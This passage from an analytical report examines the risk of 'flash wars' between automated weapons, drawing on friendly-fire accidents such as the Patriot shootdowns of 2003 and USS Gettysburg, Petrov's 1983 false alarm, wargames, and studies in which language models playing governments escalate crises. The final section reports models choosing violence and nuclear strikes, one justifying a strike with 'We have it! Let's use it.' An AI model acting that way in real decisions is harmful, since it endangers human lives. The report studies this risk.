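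Progress since September has been slow. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said on 10 November that the channel would let each side alert the other directly to serious incidents. A week later, it was still unclear from public statements who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that the details were due within days. Trump rejected any "globalist regulation" of the technology in a speech at the same summit.

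The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan's United Daily News (聯合新聞網). It also says that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first round, and that officials were preparing the second through the two countries' trade talks. By the end of the month, neither government appears to have announced a result or said that the channel was working. Finance and trade officials are a reasonable choice for handling incidents at AI companies, but they do not command military patrols. No message would be quick enough to stop an exchange of fire that lasts half a minute, but in the hours afterwards a credible admission that a machine had fired by mistake could affect whether the other government retaliates. The channel would have to connect the two defence ministries to carry such an admission.

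## Evidence from accidents with automated weapons and warning systems

A government is more likely to believe such an admission if it knows that machines sometimes fire by mistake. Air-defence and missile-warning systems have the longest record of such errors, because armed forces have let computers identify targets for decades.

### The Tornado, 23 March 2003

The best-documented cases involve Patriot, a US Army system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. Its computer classifies each object the radar detects and shows it to the crew as a symbol. The engineering psychologist John Hawley explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that an operator must authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

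At 2:48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the Tornado had just begun its descent when its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They sent a friend-or-foe query, a coded signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. With about a minute to decide, they fired. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

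Much had gone wrong before that minute began. The criteria were very broad, covering anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery did not have it loaded. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. FlightGlobal reports that the operators were newly trained and watching up to 50 tracks at the time.

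The crew made the decision to fire, so Scharre's main safeguard was in place. It failed because they knew little beyond what the computer showed them, and their one independent check, the friend-or-foe query, returned the wrong result. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew had followed the existing procedures and rules of engagement.

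### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders ordered Patriot units to put their launchers on standby so that officers could check each target again before firing. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready status.

On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false radar track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare for a shot. But the batteries under him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker found no missile and picked up a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Nathan White, was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk and died instantly, according to The Register (2004).

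The precaution that commanders added after the first accident therefore contributed to the second, because it gave an order to get ready the effect of an order to fire. Scharre argues that to control an automated system, an operator must be able to predict what it will do and correct it in time. The director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure, so he could not predict what his order would do. A military circuit breaker could lead to the same kind of accident if it holds back the launchers but leaves the software in automatic mode, because the launchers may then fire when someone ends the pause.

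Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* that Patriot had no reason to fire at any aeroplane because the Iraqi air force was grounded. The crews might well have agreed, but in both cases the computer had classified the target as a missile.

### Two in eleven, or two in 41,000

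Patriot looks less reliable when its two mistakes are compared with its number of engagements than when they are compared with the number of coalition flights. The Defense Science Board (2005) counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged, eight of them successfully and one probably so. Adding the two aircraft gives the 11 engagements that Hawley mentions. The coalition had about 60 batteries and made some 41,000 flights.

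| Compared with | Number | Rate of mistaken shoot-downs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patriot engagements | 11 | 18 per cent |
| Coalition flights | About 41,000 | About 1 in 20,500 |
| Times a battery could have observed a friendly aircraft | Millions | Below 1 in 500,000 |

These rates are compatible because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. If the computer had mistaken only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would still have produced about four false targets alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its targets would have been friendly. Patrols in a crisis would face the same problem, since they would have many harmless encounters for each real attack.

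But eleven engagements are too few for a precise estimate. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share of mistaken engagements is about 2 to 52 per cent.

The Defense Science Board thought Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks but not airspace full of friendly aircraft, and it recommended giving operators more control. It also found that the encrypted friend-or-foe system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

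### Automation bias, and the opposite error

Many writers treat the Patriot accidents as examples of automation bias. Patriot crews learned, in the Ministry of Defence's words, to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Hawley, who had warned about over-reliance on automation in an unpublished 1992 paper, thinks unwarranted trust was a major cause. After Patriot's first use against missiles in 1991, the Army cut training and assigned less experienced crews, despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), operators had spent 12 years training mainly for ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything else in the air had atrophied.

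The Patriot crew's shootdown of the Tornado is at least as good an example of bad information as of automation bias. Automation bias means not checking the machine, and the crew did check. Their superiors had also taught them to trust the system. With about a minute left and no view of the wider airspace, they would have been risking their lives on a guess if they had overruled the computer.

People can also make mistakes by ignoring correct information from a machine. On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Seven minutes later, the Vincennes shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

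The airliner's transponder was sending a civilian code, and the ship's Aegis system correctly recorded that the plane was climbing. But members of the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship, and one of them linked it to a military code that probably came from another aircraft at the airport. The captain had less than four minutes between hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. Navy investigators concluded that the crew, under stress and expecting an attack, had unconsciously distorted the data to fit that expectation. If the crew had relied more on Aegis, the passengers might have survived.

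Telling operators to trust their machines less is therefore not enough. Hawley warns that in a large missile attack, operators who distrusted the system could not keep up. He wants crews to use difficult cases to learn when to trust the system, but this learning takes longer than the Army has been willing to allow. Operators also find it hard to stay alert when almost nothing happens. Major General Michael Vane, who asked Hawley's laboratory for help after the 2003 accidents, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

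### The false alarm of 26 September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. The computer reported an American missile launch and then four more. Three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and relations with Washington were very bad. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket flames.

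Petrov later gave several reasons for doubting the computer. He expected a real attack to begin with hundreds of missiles, because he thought the United States would gain little by launching only five. He considered the system unfinished, and ground radars had detected nothing. Software that only analysed satellite images could not have taken American motives into account. Petrov also had more time than the Patriot crew, because American land-based missiles needed about half an hour to reach the Soviet Union.

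Petrov probably reduced the risk of war, but nobody can know by how much, or whether he saved the world, as popular accounts often say he did. He had no authority to launch missiles. If he had confirmed the alarm, senior officers and political leaders would still have had to decide on a response, and they might have noticed that the radars showed nothing. But they would have had only minutes, and they would have started from a warning that their own duty officer believed.

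Petrov's case doesn't prove that doubting a warning is always wise. Every warning of a nuclear attack since the Second World War has been false, so an officer who dismissed them all would have been right each time, but would also dismiss a warning of a real attack. Petrov said he had not been certain. Another officer on duty that night might have reported the attack as real, and a government can't count on having someone on duty who will judge correctly.

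### The Red Sea and Kuwait

The US cruiser Gettysburg repeated several of the Patriot mistakes on 21 December 2024. It was protecting the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea from drones and missiles launched by Yemen's Houthi movement. Between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. GMT it fired two missiles at two of the carrier's own F/A-18s, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The first jet's crew ejected before the missile hit, and the second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet.

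As in 2003, the friend-or-foe system had failed, and the data link that shared aircraft positions had been unreliable. The sailors on watch did not know the friend-or-foe system was faulty, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. They believed all friendly aircraft had landed. The cruiser had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and had not helped plan that day's strikes. The captain himself decided to shoot, and the Navy's investigation found the decision "neither responsible nor prudent".

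The order to stop was also slow to come. Somebody called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," and the carrier group's lawyer noticed friendly tracks where the display had shown a missile, but the battle watch captain did not order anyone to hold fire for almost five minutes. By then the firing was long over, though the ship had also targeted a third jet.

That delay suggests that the 120 seconds in the earlier example is optimistic. With a reply every ten seconds and a response ratio of 1.1, an exchange grows to 3.1 times its original strength in two minutes and about 17 times in five. The aircraft were also on the same side as the sailors on the Gettysburg, and their crews could tell the sailors what was happening.

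The latest case may not involve an automated weapon. On 2 March 2026, the third day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es by mistake. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) reports that Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking at the time and that all six crew members survived. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) suspected a Patriot battery and connected the incident to the dangers of AI. But people familiar with the matter told Air & Space Forces Magazine that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18, a piloted jet, was probably responsible. Janes said that a press report of a single F/A-18 shooting down all three remained uncorroborated. Until investigators publish their findings, the case is poor evidence about automation.

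### Why the shooting stopped

None of these accidents involved two hostile automated systems fighting each other. The victims in 2003, 2024 and 2026 were on the same side as the shooter, the satellites in 1983 responded to sunlight, and Flight 655 was an unarmed airliner.

The closest case to a flash war is a third Patriot incident from 2003. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that a battery mistakenly tracked an American F-16, which bombed a radar in response. The Defense Science Board adds that the attackers had mistaken the battery for an enemy one. Nobody was hurt. Each side misidentified the other, and the first response ratio was far above 1 because the pilot answered a radar signal with a weapon. But a person flew the jet, and none of these accounts mentions return fire from the battery.

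Two automated systems might have kept firing at each other. Patriot's rules let crews fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence, so an uncrewed aircraft and a battery in automatic mode could each have treated the other's shots as a reason to fire back. But an exchange between one aircraft and one radar would soon have ended unless other units had joined in.

Friendly fire is also easier to stop because both parties have the same commanders. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force, which controlled the Patriot units, took away their authority to fire, even in self-defence. The units launched no more missiles during the campaign. In effect, one headquarters imposed a circuit breaker on everyone. As Hawley notes, it was lucky that Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, because a crew often has too little time to ask for permission.

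Flight 655 is the only case here in which one government's mistake killed another's citizens during an armed confrontation. Many Iranian leaders believed the United States had shot the airliner down deliberately. Iran protested at the United Nations and later sued in the International Court of Justice, but it did not retaliate with a comparable attack. Two weeks after the shoot-down, it accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq. Some historians think it did so partly because it feared the United States was about to enter that war.

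A government can therefore mistake an accident for an attack and still back down. But Iran's leaders had days to think, and after nearly eight years of war with Iraq they were in no position to fight the United States as well. Neither condition would hold if automated weapons responded within seconds.

### Why a clean record proves little

We can safely say that no large flash war has happened, because one would have left wrecks and casualties. That is only weak evidence that one is unlikely, since armed automated systems from rival states have rarely faced each other with permission to fire. Many of their encounters would not count as tests, because captains like Galluch sail for months with their automatic rules switched off.

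Near misses are harder to find than shoot-downs. Hawley knows of the 1991 near misses only from anecdotes, and outsiders did not hear of Petrov's decision until the 1990s. Armed forces are slow to publish even fatal accidents. The Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot is classified. The military took more than 20 months to release its findings on the F/A-18, according to *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004). The Navy released its report on the Gettysburg a year after the shoot-down and left out the names and punishments of those responsible. In December 2026, the Associated Press obtained an Army report on an Iranian drone strike that had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait nine months earlier. More than 50 of its nearly 400 pages were completely blank, according to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in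 Kuwait* (2026).

Besides secrecy, incompatible data formats can hinder an investigation. The British inquiry into the Tornado took a year, partly because the United States supplied technical data in a format that British systems could not easily read, according to the UK Public Accounts Committee's *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report*. The two countries were close allies and shared their evidence willingly. Two enemies might never establish that a clash between their machines was an accident, and it would then be recorded as an ordinary attack.

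The accidents could also make automation look more dangerous than it now is, since armed forces change their equipment and training after each one. The Army now teaches Patriot crews to question the computer, and the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the Gettysburg incident. The Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times by then, so such mistakes were rare compared with the number of threats. But Hawley reported in 2017 that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in Patriot tests, particularly in situations crews had not trained for. The Gettysburg lost track of friendly aircraft 21 years after the Patriot batteries did, and for several of the same reasons. Horowitz expects armies to learn with experience how far to trust their machines, but on this evidence that may take decades, even with equipment they own and can test.

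## Evidence from wargames and experiments with people

To study how governments would behave if their automated forces clashed, researchers have to invent a crisis and ask people to play it out. In a wargame, players act as commanders or political leaders, choose their moves, and learn the results from an opposing team or the organisers. Two of the games most relevant to flash war seem to contradict each other. In one, at the American research organisation RAND, machines escalated a crisis in ways the players couldn't manage. In the other, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, players who faced a rival with AI mostly looked for ways to slow the crisis down.

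### RAND's game of decisions at machine speed

RAND published the results of its wargame in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and eight colleagues. The researchers wanted to find out whether decisions at machine speed could make a conflict escalate at machine speed. In the scenario, as Wong described it in the RAND interview *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), China is the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to balance against it, and all four countries have autonomous systems.

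They had speculated that robots might destroy only each other, in a war that nobody cared about or even noticed. Instead, the fighting grew until it killed people, and Wong said the first deaths made it "a different game". She also said the machines escalated in ways the players had not expected. The report concludes that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation.

The players had some control over how autonomous their forces were, and they used different settings to signal resolve. In Scharre's account, armies automate because they need speed or fear falling behind. The players also did it to make their threats believable, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window. Once a commander has let the machines fire by themselves, a threat to retaliate is no longer a bluff, but only because the commander really has given up some control.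 A government might therefore create the conditions for a flash war on purpose, even though it hopes to avoid one. But an opponent can't see a software setting, and an Aegis ship looks the same in Auto-Special as in manual, so the government would have to announce the change and get its opponent to believe it.

RAND also concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. This is a reason to expect a high response ratio. If one side holds its fire for a minute as a gesture, an officer might recognise it, but software might treat that side only as an easier target. An article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan, which discusses the game, predicts that machines will have to deter each other. Machines feel no fear, so this would work only if programmers on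 both sides had written rules for holding back.

Much of the game's outcome came from its premise. The forces in the scenario did not exist, so the organisers had to decide how the machines would behave, including whether they would fire before a player could stop them. If machines react in seconds and players take minutes, the players cannot control some of the escalation. The players' own choices are more informative. They used autonomy to impress their opponents, and they cared much more about deaths than about wrecked equipment. Wong and her colleagues call the report exploratory and recommend games with other scenarios. They also want armed forces to assess how likely new systems are to cause escalation before using them in a conflict.

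In some exercises, players have even less to decide. Harvard's Davis Center describes Red Horizon, in which players had seconds to stop a nuclear-armed AI and one specialist had to cancel its weapons by hand. The exercise may be good practice for an emergency, but it is not evidence that an AI would attack, because the attack was part of the scenario.

### CSIS's experiment with a rival's AI

In CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, Benjamin Jensen, Yasir Atalan and Jose Macias list flash wars among the dangers that other writers expect from military AI. They object that nobody had tested these fears beyond literature reviews, alternative scenarios and illustrative wargames. In early 2023 CSIS ran two tabletop exercises as a randomised experiment. The 29 players each had at least ten years of national security experience.

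Every player played Green State, which had a treaty with the smaller Orange State. Orange had a maritime dispute with Purple State, and both Green and Purple had nuclear weapons and a second-strike capability. Without telling the players, CSIS had fixed Purple's moves in advance so that Purple would escalate whatever they did. CSIS divided the players at random and gave everyone the same briefing except for one intelligence estimate. Some players knew how advanced Purple's AI was, and that it roughly matched Green's. The others knew that Purple had AI, but not how much or how Purple used it.

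| Round | What Purple did | What players chose | Difference between the groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Started a crisis with Orange | Three of 24 diplomatic, informational, military or economic measures | None that was statistically significant |
| 2 | Struck an airfield and a naval base in Orange, killing up to 20 Orange troops and four Green advisers | A military response and the part of Purple's military network to hit | None that was statistically significant |
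| 3 | Struck targets across Orange and Green, including early-warning radars, and threatened to use nuclear weapons | A military response and the part of Purple's military network to hit | Significantly more aggressive responses from players who didn't know the extent of Purple's AI |

Players also rated the nuclear risk of their own responses from 1 to 6, and the two groups' ratings did not differ significantly.

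The experiment's design can't show whether AI is inherently escalatory, though CSIS says the first-round result contradicts that view. Both groups faced a rival with AI, so the comparison measures only the effect of knowing how much AI the rival has. The same players might have behaved differently against a rival without AI, and CSIS acknowledges that future experiments should include such a rival.

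The experiment also had so few players that the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that there was none. Suppose the 29 players were split about evenly, and 30 per cent of one group favoured a forceful response. Nearly four-fifths of the other group would have had to favour one for the experiment to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference.

The two groups of players may have differed even in the first round. CSIS graded the measures from 1 (mild) to 6 (severe). Players who knew the extent of Purple's AI chose the mildest measures ten times, compared with four times for those who didn't. Level 3 measures made up 36 per cent of choices among players who knew and 60 per cent among those who didn't. By a simple test, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 3 per cent of the time. But each player made three choices and there were six levels to compare, so it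 may still be a fluke. CSIS thinks players who couldn't tell what Purple's systems could do took stronger steps to find out.

The third round fits that interpretation. Players who knew about Purple's AI chose limited strikes that left Purple a way out, while those who didn't know argued for escalating to de-escalate. This supports Scharre's worry about secret software, but for a different reason. Secrecy seems to have raised the response ratio even though people made every decision.

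The discussions also raised a dilemma about what to attack. Players who knew about Purple's AI considered attacking the systems that help its leaders decide, because this might slow the crisis and give people a chance to respond. Some other players worried that cutting Purple's communications would make bad algorithms worse by leaving them with old information. Both points are sensible, but they conflict, because an attack that slows the enemy's leaders may leave its machines following the last instructions they received, as happened to the submersibles in Leys's scenario.

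CSIS also gives a theoretical reason to expect fewer false alarms. Wars are rare, so software that learns from past data should treat a surge in reconnaissance flights as routine. Suppose one surge in 1,000 comes before an attack, and a warning program flags 99 per cent of those surges and 5 per cent of the rest. When it raises the alarm, the chance of an attack is only about 2 per cent, and a well-designed program would take that into account. The argument holds only if the software has learned from ordinary peacetime data. A program trained in simulations full of attacks, as Husain's combat software might be, could be much more likely to predict one.

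### Losing a drone and losing a crew

Better-controlled games support Wong's remark that deaths changed everything. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) gave seven teams half an hour to plan a response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance plane over a neighbouring American ally. All 28 players had military experience. Four teams heard that the plane was a Predator drone. The other three heard the same scenario, except that the plane was an MC-12, a small piloted aircraft, and its crew of four had died.

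All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, and none of the four that lost a drone did. Two of those three also planned to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies. Lin-Greenberg doesn't claim statistical proof from seven teams, but the split is unlikely to be luck. If three of the seven teams were going to recommend strikes whichever aircraft they lost, the chance that they would be exactly the three that had lost a crew is 1 in 35.

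He then put a similar case to 158 US military officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to an airstrike on the missile site. On average they chose milder responses when the aircraft was a drone than when it had a pilot, even if the pilot survived, so deaths explain only part of the difference.

Cost may be another part of the explanation. A Predator costs just over $4 million and an MC-12 about $17 million, and one player called the drone "a mostly disposable asset". But the United States also showed restraint in 2019 after Iran shot down a Navy drone worth $130 million, responding with a cyberattack instead of an airstrike. President Trump said it would have made "a big, big difference" if somebody had been on board.

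People seem to respond to the loss of a machine with something weaker than the attack, such as a diplomatic protest or a show of force. Even the teams that had lost a crew tried to keep their retaliation roughly equal to the attack. One of these teams chose to hit a single missile site, after a member had argued for destroying a whole company of them.

But the finding covers only responses that people choose. An automated battery would distinguish between a lost drone and a lost crew only if someone had programmed it to. The restraint may also be temporary, since Lin-Greenberg expects repeated losses to bring stronger responses. One of the teams that lost a drone wanted fighter jets to escort later flights, which would put pilots within range of the same missiles. A second incident could then lead to the strikes that players avoided after the first.

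Lin-Greenberg found in a separate wargame that restraint also makes drones more tempting to shoot down. If each incident were a third as likely to escalate but incidents became four times as common, the overall risk would rise by a third. Lin-Greenberg writes in a later book that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", according to MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*. These intermediate options give leaders more chances to stop, but they also make it easier to start escalating.

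Commanders may use robotic vehicles to draw enemy fire. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) describes two games between small American and Russian ground units in which players often used such vehicles as bait. This is reasonable once a war has begun, but in a tense border area it would cause the exchanges of fire that a flash war requires. In the games, opponents could also exploit the weaknesses of remotely operated vehicles more easily than those of autonomous ones, which gives armies another reason to take people out of the loop.

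### When a machine does the shooting

Lin-Greenberg varied what the Americans lost, but he did not test how people respond when a machine fires the missile. Once a flash war began, much would depend on whether a government that had lost people would hold back because the attack was a machine's malfunction. A survey experiment could test this fairly cheaply by describing one deadly attack to officers, telling some that a commander had ordered it and others that an autonomous weapon had malfunctioned, and comparing the responses they recommended.

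Recent surveys seem to cover other questions. Resnick Samotin (2026), at the US Military Academy, used a survey experiment to study automation bias in armed forces, and described the evidence on how armed forces interact with AI as limited. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* examines public opinion in several countries. Earlier experiments relied mostly on American respondents and often used scenarios with terrorist targets, which may have made people more willing to approve of such weapons. Studies like these help predict whether governments will adopt and trust automated weapons, but not whether they would forgive an enemy's malfunction.

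A government might see an attack caused by a malfunction as less hostile than one its rival ordered. But it might also blame the rival for deploying a weapon that could malfunction, or refuse to believe that there had been a mistake, as many Iranian leaders did after Flight 655.

One pair of games suggests another difference in how people treat human and machine opponents. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), a team of Americans playing China faced two versions of the US National Security Council in a crisis over Taiwan, one run by people and one by an AI. The team backed down against the people. Against the AI, it decided to attack Kinmen and Matsu, islands that Taiwan controls close to the Chinese coast, to prepare for an invasion. The institute suggests that the AI had signalled that it would try to minimise confrontation, while the human council had seemed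 readier to fight.

Many other things could explain a difference between two games, and Americans may be poor judges of what China would do. But the result illustrates a problem with programming restraint into a machine. Weak replies make an accidental exchange die out, but they may encourage an enemy who is considering a deliberate attack.

### Why the games disagree

RAND and CSIS reached different results largely because they treated time differently. Machines in RAND's game could act faster than the players, while nothing happened in the CSIS games until the players had finished talking. The breaks between rounds worked like a perfect circuit breaker, stopping both sides for as long as people needed, so players could not have lost control to their machines. There was also no feedback, because Purple followed a script and players could not calm it by holding back or provoke it by hitting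 harder. Lin-Greenberg's teams also had time to talk, and they planned without an opponent who could respond.

The results are compatible if a clash has two stages, with machines firing at each other first and people later deciding what to do about the losses. RAND's game deals with the first stage, on its organisers' assumptions, while CSIS and Lin-Greenberg studied the kind of decisions leaders would make in the second. Much then depends on whether the machines kill anyone before people take over. In the earlier example of two forces with 100 missiles each, the exchange reached nearly 200 missiles, or 21 if one side capped its fire. If each missile had a 2 per cent chance of killing someone, the chance of no deaths would be about 2 per cent after 200 missiles but 65 per cent after 21. A cap on automatic fire could therefore make the human response milder as well as shorten the exchange.

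Tom Shugart of CNAS and Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution organised a game set in the South China Sea six years in the future (Breaking Defense, 2024). The United States sends a carrier group to support the Philippines against China. Both the United States and China have large numbers of uncrewed boats, small submarines and aircraft, some under remote control and others run by AI. Shugart argues that existing rules for encounters at sea and in the air do not suit such forces. According to Breaking Defense, some rules cover only vessels with crews, while others require precautions that an uncrewed vessel can't take, such as keeping lookouts on duty at all times. Two navies could each believe they were following the rules and still disagree about whether an approaching drone had broken them.

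### Plausible routes and unknown odds

Wargames are best at finding such gaps. Wong cites the economist Thomas Schelling, who said that even very intelligent people can't list the things that haven't occurred to them. A player in a game may do one of those things, such as using autonomy settings as a signal or sending piloted escorts to protect drones. Games also let researchers hear the reasons behind a decision, which surveys usually can't capture.

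Wargames and experiments with people can't show how likely any of these routes to escalation is. If a game is played once and escalates, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the chance of escalation runs from 2.5 to 100 per cent. That range applies only to the same game with similar players. Repeating the game would narrow the range but would not give the probability of a real flash war, because the organisers begin with a crisis that may never happen.

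Some features of games probably make players too aggressive. Lin-Greenberg warns that low stakes and short timelines may lead them to take risks they would avoid in reality. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) say games also give players a strong bias toward action. CSIS's players, for instance, had to choose three measures in the first round, when a real government might have preferred to wait.

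Other features have the opposite effect. CSIS told its players to deter Purple while limiting the risk of a broader war, which may explain why many of them looked for a peaceful way out. Leaders who cared more about winning the dispute might have been less patient. Both CSIS and Lin-Greenberg want more players from outside the United States, which matters because a response ratio depends on how both sides behave.

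League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, say that most of the supposedly analytic wargames they have reviewed lack enough control runs or a proper measure of statistical significance. To isolate the effect of machine speed, researchers would have to run the same crisis many times, with and without weapons that fire between the players' turns, while keeping the players' goals and experience constant. League and Dawson doubt that even a well-funded programme could run enough games with human players to account for all the variables.

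## Evidence from simulations in which language models make the decisions

Researchers can run the same crisis hundreds of times with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, so they avoid the shortage of games that League and Dawson describe. In studies published since 2024, models acting as governments have often escalated, sometimes as far as nuclear war. How far they escalate depends heavily on the model, its instructions and the rules of the game. But none of these games lets one side act faster than the other, so they test only part of the flash-war argument.

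### Eight nations run by one model

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had copies of a single model run eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. Each day, every nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike. Another model then described the consequences to all eight nations. The researchers told the models that their actions would have real consequences and didn't mention that this was a simulation.

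An escalation score summarized each nation's behavior. An attempt to de-escalate scored −2 points, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violence 28 and a nuclear strike 60. The table gives averages over ten games per model, in a scenario with no prior attacks.

| Model | Violent actions per game | Nuclear strikes per game | Daily score per nation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 0 | 9.8 |
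| GPT-3.5 | 11.4 | 1.2 | 20.9 |
| Claude 2.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 6.0 | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4-Base | 16.3 | 20.4 | 19.1 |

Every model escalated at the start, and none significantly de-escalated over the 14 days. In some games the escalation score jumped by more than half in a single day, and the researchers found no pattern that would have predicted these jumps. GPT-3.5's eight nations took nearly 600 actions in a game, and 0.21 per cent of its actions were nuclear strikes, which is more than one strike per game on average.

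The score can mislead, so the counts of violent and nuclear actions are a better guide to the danger. GPT-4 never used violence, yet it scored more than twice as high as Llama-2-Chat, which launched nuclear strikes. GPT-4 scored higher because it took many more actions, most of them mild. GPT-4-Base made about 20 nuclear strikes per game and still scored slightly below GPT-3.5.

GPT-4-Base is a version of GPT-4 without the later training that rewards a model for answers people rate highly. It once justified a nuclear attack by saying, "We have it! Let's use it." The contrast with GPT-4 suggests that this training helps a great deal, although GPT-3.5 had received it too.

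Rivera and colleagues suspect that the models learned to escalate from writing on international relations, which focuses more on how conflicts escalate than on how they de-escalate, but they did not test this. Computer players in much older wargames also used nuclear weapons more than people did, so the cause may not be specific to language models.

### The same crisis for people and models

Rivera and colleagues' game had no human players, so it can't show whether officials would have escalated less. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared people with models. They gave the same crisis to 214 national security experts in 48 teams and to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Each model imitated whole teams of experts, in 80 games per set-up.

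The players advised the US president in an imagined 2026 crisis, in which an American carrier group faced many small Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. They first chose rules for a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second move, they learned that the president had used the weapon regardless of their advice, and that a misfire had caused casualties among the militia. They then planned a response to China, which tried either to escalate or to keep things as they were.

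GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The more capable models were less like people. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, so the more capable ones weren't simply more warlike. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to use the AI weapon for automated targeting. Such rules matter for flash war because they determine, before any clash, how much a machine may do by itself.

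Both people and models often responded aggressively to the misfire. Even among the expert teams that had tried to de-escalate in the first move, about 65 per cent took aggressive action in the second. The figure for the models was between 73 and 86 per cent, but the size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 48 human teams. The players were on the side whose weapon had misfired, so the game doesn't show whether the victims of a malfunction would forgive it.

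Instructions sometimes had the opposite of their intended effect. When Lamparth and colleagues added the president's priorities, which included avoiding escalation, GPT-3.5 fired at the Chinese boats more often. Describing every team member as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to any model. The imaginary team members rarely disagreed, and the researchers called their discussions a "farcical harmony". If an army used such a model to predict how a particular enemy leader would react, the prediction might reflect the model's own tendencies more than the leader's.

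*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Xu and colleagues found results like Rivera's in 12 later models, including Claude 3.5, GPT-4o and o1. But models from the same period can differ greatly. When Jensen and colleagues put 400 scenarios to seven models, the small Llama 3.1 8B escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

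### Payne's nuclear crises

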